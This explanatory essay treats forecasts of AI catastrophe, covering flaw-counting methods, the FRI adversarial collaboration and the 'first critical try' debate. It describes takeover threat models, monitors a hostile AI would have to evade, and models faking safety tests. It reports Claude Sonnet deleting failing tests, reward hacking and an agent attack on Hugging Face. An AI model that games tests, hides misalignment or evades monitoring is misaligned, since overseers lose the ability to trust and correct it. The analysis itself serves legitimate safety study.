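A lab can also use capture-recapture to estimate how many flaws remain without planting any. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a plan and another, working separately, finds 15. Ten flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If they also found half of all the flaws, their 15 are half of the total, which must be

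20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Between them, the reviewers found 25 different flaws, so about five remain.

If the two reviewers share a blind spot, this estimate is too low. Suppose the plan has another ten flaws of a new kind that neither reviewer would recognise. The true number left is then 15, but the estimate is still five because both lists stay the same. Flaws that are easy for everyone to spot also push the estimate down, because they make the lists overlap more. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the mathematics and the other on the experiments, the lists will hardly overlap even if both do excellent work. With only two flaws in common, the formula would give a total of 150.

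The method works poorly for the most serious flaws because there are few of them. If one reviewer finds three serious flaws and the other finds two, with one in common, the estimate is six in total, two of them unfound. If they had two in common, the estimate would be three in total, with none unfound. Because a single flaw can change the result this much, the author should report how many flaws the estimate is based on.

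### Counting what turns up later

The third way is for a lab to record every serious flaw its reviewers catch, then count how many more come to light later. If the reviewers caught 40 and 10 more come to light over the next year, they missed at least 10 of 50, or 20%. The 36% figure for ciphers, from the first round of NIST's competition, came from a count like this.

The true miss rate may be higher than the measured rate, because some flaws stay hidden. The measured rate also depends on how hard people look. A lab that stops examining a plan after approving it will find no further flaws and might conclude that its miss rate is zero, so the author should say who did the later checking and for how long.

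Unlike a planted-flaw test, later discovery can reveal kinds of flaw that nobody had thought of. If six of the ten late discoveries were of kinds missing from the reviewers' guidelines, then so were at least 12% of the 50 known flaws. The lab can use that figure in place of the invented "fifth" in the calculation above. But a flaw that shows up only in a far more capable AI won't be counted until someone has built that AI, when it may be too late to fix the flaw.

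None of the three methods can therefore put a firm upper limit on the miss rate for entirely new flaws. An author mainly worried about those should include the probability that such a flaw exists as a separate line in the calculation. Otherwise, readers will think that a reassuring test of familiar flaws also covers new ones, or that the possibility of new flaws makes the test worthless.

### Choosing a test with an opponent

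An author who picks the tests alone may pick ones that are easy to pass. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together. Each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, and then they agree on what evidence would change each side's view. Psychologists have used this method to study whether political ideology is associated with rigid beliefs. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) reports two preregistered studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested three competing hypotheses.

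The first step is to find where the two sides differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 AI experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers and academics gave similar ratings, averaging 3.71 and 3.35, to the statement that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. They differed more on whether we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so these averages are uncertain, but they suggest that a test of whether people can shut down a misbehaving AI would be more useful to these two groups than another argument about drives.

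Each side then writes down how likely it thinks each result is and what it would believe after seeing it. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 60% chance that an approved plan has a serious flaw, and an optimist thinks 10%. They agree to give the plan to an outside team for six months, and both think the team has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one. If the team finds one, both go to 100%. If it finds nothing, the pessimist should fall to about 43% and the optimist to about 5%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to zero in the first case and about 38 in the second, so this is a good test for them either way.

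### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried something similar on a much larger question. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group were specialists, mostly recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

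The participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk.

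The two sides could summarise each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. They also agreed about more than the headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

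The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts, and mostly chose ones that would have an answer by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, from which FRI chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild.

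For a typical pair from opposite camps, the answer should close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. Most of that narrowing would come from a "no", which would make the concerned side a little less worried. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

Conservation of expected evidence is part of the reason. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. The question about 2100 is also much broader than whether one plan has a flaw, and no single result by 2030 could settle most of it.

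Some questions that divided the two groups did not affect their forecasts of catastrophe. The concerned group thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and the sceptics thought it 10% likely, but neither group's median forecast depended on the answer. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which is a poor crux for anyone hoping to learn from events.

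In the comments on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI's summary of the project, one person suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with history. Another replied that this was probably why, but that a complicated argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. The reply has some force, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. A superforecaster's record is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy about 2100 than about next year's elections.

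### What has happened to the questions since

One question asked whether, by 2030, an AI would be responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem (the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems). The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also on the Millennium list.

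Under FRI's wording, a panel still has to agree that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of a solution. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But with two such problems solved, it is hard to see how the panel could answer "no".

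This was one of the most striking achievements on FRI's list, but the participants had said it would hardly matter. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. These were ten-minute forecasts, and some participants may feel differently now that it has happened. But anyone who cites the proof as evidence that alignment is hard, or easy, should explain why people on both sides expected to learn so little from it.

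July's attack on Hugging Face is closer to what they disagreed about, but the wording of the questions makes it hard to judge what the attack settles. Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. Autonomous hacking was on the list of behaviours that count as seeking power, so the attack seems to meet that condition. It is less clear whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system if the company keeps the underlying model. The attack alone also doesn't settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

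Rosenberg and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that people can imagine different events when given the same condition. Asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried person may imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic imagines a technicality. They could then seem to disagree about what the same event would mean. Opponents can reduce this problem by describing a few borderline cases in advance and agreeing how each would count.

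### A checklist for other people's arguments

Readers can ask these questions of anyone who argues from expert failure, or from expert success:

1. Is the author searching for flaws, setting a safety requirement or making a forecast? Only a forecast needs answers to all the questions below.
2. Which plan, which reviewers and what kind of flaw does the author have in mind?
3. Where does the miss rate come from, and how similar were those reviewers and flaws to these?
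4. What reason does the author give, apart from the reviewers' fallibility, for thinking that the flaw exists?
5. What else would have to go wrong before a missed flaw caused a disaster?
6. Does the author report the total probability, or only the conditional one?
7. How strong is the evidence for the risk and, separately, how strong is the evidence against it? CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that policymakers ask both. An estimate of 50% could reflect good evidence on each side or no evidence at all.
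8. Which result would change the author's estimate, by how much, and did the author say so before seeing it?

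## A worked case: getting alignment right on the first critical try

Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the first critical try accept its premise that developers can't safely practise on an AI that is able to kill everyone, but reject its conclusion about how likely that makes a disaster. This makes the argument a good case for applying all the steps.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop developers from changing its goals, so developers can make mistakes, notice them and try again. In the second, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Developers need their methods to work in the second period but can test them only in the first.

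The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares getting alignment right on the first critical try to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

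Engineers often face a milder version of this problem. In a LessWrong discussion of the argument, one participant pointed out that crash tests work well because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test because engineers can put parts in a vacuum chamber but can't easily reproduce years in orbit. Many satellites still work the first time. The participant thought AI would be harder to test than either, because a superintelligence would know whether it had a real chance to take over. Testing it would be like testing a satellite that switches to different software after launch.

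An obvious remedy is to fool the AI into thinking it can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for a fake weapon is not the AI that will one day build a real one and understand it in detail. Researchers might instead study the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do, but the prediction would depend on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested on a superintelligence.

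They also give an example of how good evidence can mislead. Suppose aliens had promised humanity great wealth if it made an interstellar delivery and destruction if it failed. Physicists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have had a great many successful predictions supporting those laws, and only a few small anomalies, such as Mercury's orbit, against them. The delivery would still have failed, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light.

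The argument is hard to fault as a safety requirement, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it this way when they conclude that researchers should not rush ahead. But their book's title is a forecast. So is the figure in *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the danger, in which the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon respond aggressively. Supporting either forecast requires estimating how likely the methods are to fail. Newton's laws are only one case of a successful theory that did not carry over, and one case can't show how often that happens.

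In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that human science could overcome all the difficulties he lists if it had 100 years and unlimited retries. But he claims that we are not on course to overcome them in time without retries.

### Twenty-four changes

MIRI argued in *The Problem* that many alignment problems don't appear in weak AIs, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try with little time to iterate. In the LessWrong discussion, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this assumes a sudden jump. He argued that if roughly human-level AIs exist for a few years first, researchers could study how they go wrong and use them to help with alignment.

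Yudkowsky answered that slow progress would not remove the problem. If you raise a dragon that will one day be able to burn your city, you have to apply what you learned from the harmless baby to the adult and get it right the first time, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up.

He then gives a numerical example in which two dozen things change between the stage where we can survive a failure and the stage where we can't. Twelve of them appear earlier in some form, and researchers notice them. Researchers foresee another six and deliberately produce them in the lab, but miss the last six. Those six cause a third of the solutions that worked in testing to fail, which he concludes would kill us.

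| Assumption | Figure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Things that change | 24 | Yudkowsky later named several, but did not count them |
| Changes with earlier echoes | 12 | No count, though current AIs already cheat and lie in some tests |
| Changes that researchers foresee | 6 | No count, though many people predicted reward hacking years in advance |
| Changes that researchers miss | 6 | What remains after the other two guesses |
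| Solutions that survive | 2/3 | No count, and Yudkowsky doubts that even this many would |

All five figures are assumptions, which is fair for an illustration in a forum comment. Yudkowsky introduced them with "let's say" and meant them to be generous, since he was describing a world far more careful than ours. But the conclusion also depends on how many solutions there are and how many of them have to work, and he gave neither number.

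### Do all the solutions have to work?

Another participant replied that if two thirds of our solutions survive, it seems unreasonable to conclude that we are dead. Suppose several monitors watch an AI's thoughts, and developers shut the AI down if any monitor flags a problem. A hostile AI would have to get past every monitor, so one reliable monitor would be enough to stop it.

Suppose there are six solutions and each has a 2/3 chance of surviving. If developers need all six and the failures are independent, the chance of success is

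(2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09.

If any one solution is enough, the chance is

1 − (1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.999.

The same six solutions therefore give either a 9% or a 99.9% chance of survival, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The solutions could also fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of something that defeats all six at once, such as an AI that can read and edit the computer they run on. To keep each solution's overall chance at 2/3, its chance has to be about 74% when this doesn't happen. This table gives the chance of success:

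| What developers need | Independent failures | 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All six solutions | 9% | 15% |
| One of two solutions for each of three problems | 70% | 73% |
| Any one solution | 99.9% | 90% |

The common cause improves the odds in the top row because it makes failures happen together, which leaves more cases in which nothing fails. In the bottom row, it makes disaster more than 70 times as likely. For anyone who relies on backups, the biggest worry is therefore something that could defeat them all, such as a blind spot that all the reviewers share.

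The middle row is probably closer to a real plan than either extreme. Monitors can back each other up, but a monitor for lies can't replace a way to make an AI accept correction. If Yudkowsky meant that exactly four of the six solutions work, success in this case depends on which two fail. Only three of the 15 pairs leave a problem with no solution, so the chance of success is 80%.

Defending "now you're dead" would require arguing that most of the problems are separate, that each is fatal and that none has a working backup. Yudkowsky said that two thirds would not be enough, because people don't succeed at this sort of thing in real life. That is a reason to expect fewer solutions to survive, but it doesn't establish how many we need.

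### Which difference matters?

We can test safety methods only before AIs are able to take over, but Shlegeris thinks this isn't a strong argument that the methods will fail afterward. A machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so someone who thinks the methods will probably fail has to say what is different about the new situation and why it would break them.

Shlegeris thinks the important question is whether the AIs are working against us. If they are, they may behave well until they can take over, and our alignment methods will look fine until then. If they aren't, there is much less reason to expect anything to go wrong just because they can take over.

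He therefore asks which comes first, AIs that want to take over or AIs that can. If AIs want to take over long before they can, researchers can study hostile AIs that are too weak to do much harm and find out what changes them. If the desire comes much later than the ability, researchers will have extremely capable, non-hostile AIs to help them. The worst case is that both come at about the same time. One participant objected that in the first case the methods would still have to carry over from weak hostile AIs to strong ones, which seems right. Shlegeris said his arguments were plausible but not very robust, and he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

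He also doubted that two dozen things would change, since machine learning doesn't normally produce so many large discontinuities. Another participant asked for examples and expected most of the changes to come one at a time if progress is gradual. A possible exception was that many AIs might decide at about the same time that joining a coup had become worthwhile.

Yudkowsky's examples included AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, AIs becoming smarter than humanity, each generation of models writing the next, and AIs gaining options they never had in training. He asked whether Shlegeris expected these to arrive far apart, with only one thing breaking at a time. Shlegeris did not expect this. But most of the examples follow from AIs becoming more capable, so it is unclear whether they count as separate changes. If they have one cause, researchers may notice all of them or none.

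Yudkowsky then pointed out that current methods were already failing, because Claude Sonnet was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. He asked how many new failures it would take before people expected another. Shlegeris replied that this failure was a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it. But he said he would expect more surprises if very strange behaviour appeared with every tenfold increase in effective computing power, and researchers could not find it in weaker models even when they knew what to look for. One of his examples was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

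Yudkowsky answered that whether researchers could have found a problem in weaker models is irrelevant, because the problems they actually miss are what kill us. He is right that the record of actual misses matters more for a forecast about today's companies. But Shlegeris was answering a different question, whether gradual progress would let careful developers learn enough, and he expects real companies to be much more reckless than the developers he described.

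### One large step or many small ones

The claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try is easy to confuse with the claim that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts the first but rejects the second. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and see which remedies work. He thinks the real problem is that companies can sell valuable AIs without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late.

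Yudkowsky argued that a deceptive AI would hide the other problems from researchers. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception itself in advance. He said that we die if they fail to solve it, but that solving it would let them study the problems it was hiding. He also sees no need for a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training an AI as its abilities gradually grow.

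In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Josh Clymer (posting as joshc, 2025) builds a more detailed story on this idea. Developers first train AIs that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They then ask these AIs to build a successor trustworthy enough for 24-month projects, and repeat the process so that no AI has to align one vastly smarter than itself. The AIs could supervise a more capable successor by giving it problems to which only they have the answers, such as forecasting questions about past events.

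Clymer doesn't claim this will work, and he accepts that the first AIs in the chain may already be scheming against their developers. He concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments are compatible with any probability of takeover from 10% to 90%.

The commenter Vaniver replied that the plan assumes a solution to alignment at the first step. In an early experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to make it look as if it was holding the ball. Vaniver expects AIs to similarly learn to give arguments that make their alignment plans look as if they will work.

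Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, put the chance of a takeover at 95% if superintelligence comes soon, but the chance that everyone dies after a takeover at only 10% to 30%. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 10% to 29% that everyone dies, as in the book's title. In most of the remaining cases, people survive but permanently lose control of almost everything, which Nesov doesn't consider a good outcome either. Quoting the 95% as a probability of extinction ignores the chance that people survive a takeover.

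Dividing a large step into small ones makes it safer only if developers can repair failures along the way. Suppose they reach superintelligence in ten upgrades, each with a 7% chance of a serious alignment failure. Without repairs, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, much the same as a single jump with even odds. If developers find and repair 90% of the failures in time, each upgrade has only a 0.7% chance of an unrepaired failure, and the chance of getting through all ten rises to 93%.

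Yudkowsky and Soares's point is that nobody can repair a failure in the last upgrade, because the AI can then take over. If only the first nine allow repairs, the chance of success is

0.993⁹ × 0.93 ≈ 0.87.

If the last upgrade is riskier than the others, with a 50% chance of failure, the chance that every upgrade succeeds is about 47%. How much the first critical try matters therefore depends on how likely the last upgrade is to fail. Gradual progress helps only if it makes that upgrade smaller or gives developers experience that still applies to it.

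*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compares Yudkowsky's and Christiano's lists with four years of progress and finds that Christiano predicted it better. For example, the methods developers used to align GPT-5.4 only had to carry over from GPT-5.2, not from GPT-3. The essay allows that gradual deployment may still prove to be a false promise. It dates from spring 2026, so its finding that capabilities had not yet jumped sharply needs checking against later models.

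Commenters on the essay said steady progress could still end badly, because the danger might stay close to zero for several versions and then rise quickly when an ordinary upgrade made a model just capable enough to fake its safety tests. Another commenter argued that Anthropic's reports gave less and less assurance that its models were aligned, because its tests relied partly on the models being unable to hide misalignment.

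### The case that iteration will suffice

Barnett and colleagues question whether we should expect a sharp line between before and after the first critical try. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't easily take over the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through this middle range, and that people will find and correct problems during that time. Similarly, if genetic engineering made each generation of humans smarter, the enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but we would have many generations to notice problems first.

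This is a forecast that developers will succeed, so it has to pass the same tests. It holds only if problems appear before an AI can take over, developers notice them and repair the cause, and the repair keeps working in much more capable AIs. The examples of Microsoft and the enhanced humans support only the idea that there will be a middle range. An AI in that range could still copy itself faster than a company can hire, or conceal a problem until it leaves the range. Barnett and colleagues also dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares's dragons because dragons don't exist, but the enhanced humans don't exist either.

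Their best evidence, the improvement in controllability from GPT-1 to GPT-5, shows that developers can notice and reduce problems in AIs that can't resist correction. It doesn't show what share of problems they fixed in time, and some patches may have hidden a problem instead of removing it. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant described a possible cycle in which a lab patches a problem just well enough to keep using the model, which leaves misalignment that is rarer and harder to detect, and then trains a more capable model.

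An alignment researcher in that discussion defended iteration by extending the story of Bob to many Bobs, who start as interns and become managers, then real mayors and then governors. To catch us completely by surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher found this very unlikely, and thought that if we fail, we will have had many chances and missed them all. July's attack on Hugging Face supports the prediction that we will see large failures while we can still survive them, though seeing them helps only if developers then fix the cause.

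Someone replied that every improvement to the monitoring still gets its final test only when an AI really can take over. An earlier AI might have had one brief thought that it couldn't win yet, and the monitors might have missed it. This is possible, but the argument is about the last step and leaves open how often monitors miss such thoughts.

### Both arguments as testable conditionals

Here is the pessimist's argument in the form from the previous section, using Yudkowsky's two thirds and otherwise invented numbers:

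> A lab's next model will be the first that could take over the world if it tried. The lab relies on six safety measures, each for a separate problem that nothing else would solve. Each has a 2/3 chance of working on the new model, because 16 of the lab's last 24 measures kept working when it moved them to a more capable model. If failures are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one measure fails. If any fails, there is a 90% chance that everyone dies. The risk that everyone dies is therefore 82%.

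And here is the optimist's:

The lab will reach that model through ten upgrades, each with a 7% chance of a serious alignment failure. Developers repaired 18 of the last 20 failures in time, so they should have a 90% chance of repairing any failure in the first nine upgrades. They can't repair a failure in the tenth. Even if every unrepaired failure kills everyone, the total risk of extinction is about 13%.

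In this form, the two sides mostly disagree about the chance that alignment fails at the last step, which the pessimist puts at 91% and the optimist at 7%. Even if developers repaired every earlier failure, the optimist's total chance of failure could not fall below 7%.

Several observations would move these estimates. The table pools new results with the old ones where it can:

| Observation | Pessimist's 82% | Optimist's 13% |
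|---|---|---|
| 22 of the next 24 safety measures keep working on a more capable model | Falls to 68% | Supports a low risk at the last step |
| Only 10 of the next 24 keep working | Rises to 88% | The 7% for the last step looks too low |
| Tests show that the six measures are really two independent solutions to each of three problems | Falls to 27% | Supports a low risk at the last step |
| Developers repair all of the next 20 failures in time | Little direct effect | Falls to 10% |
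| Developers repair only 12 of the next 20 in time | Little direct effect | Rises to 21% |
| Each large increase in computing power brings strange behaviour that researchers can't find in weaker models | Rises, because more measures will face surprises | Rises, because each upgrade is riskier |

In the discussion about Bob, one pessimist said they would become noticeably more hopeful if models almost never failed safety tests on tasks within their abilities, though this probably wouldn't change their overall view. Another participant warned that labs could lower failure rates without fixing the underlying problem. The two points are compatible if the lab also checks whether the failures return in the next model.

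Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly object that every row in the table concerns AIs that can't take over. A pessimist who expects the last upgrade to be much worse than the earlier ones can separately estimate how likely measures are to survive it. For example, the pessimist could say that measures survive an ordinary upgrade two thirds of the time but would survive the last one only a third of the time. An optimist could then ask what makes the last upgrade so different, and which of the six measures it would break.
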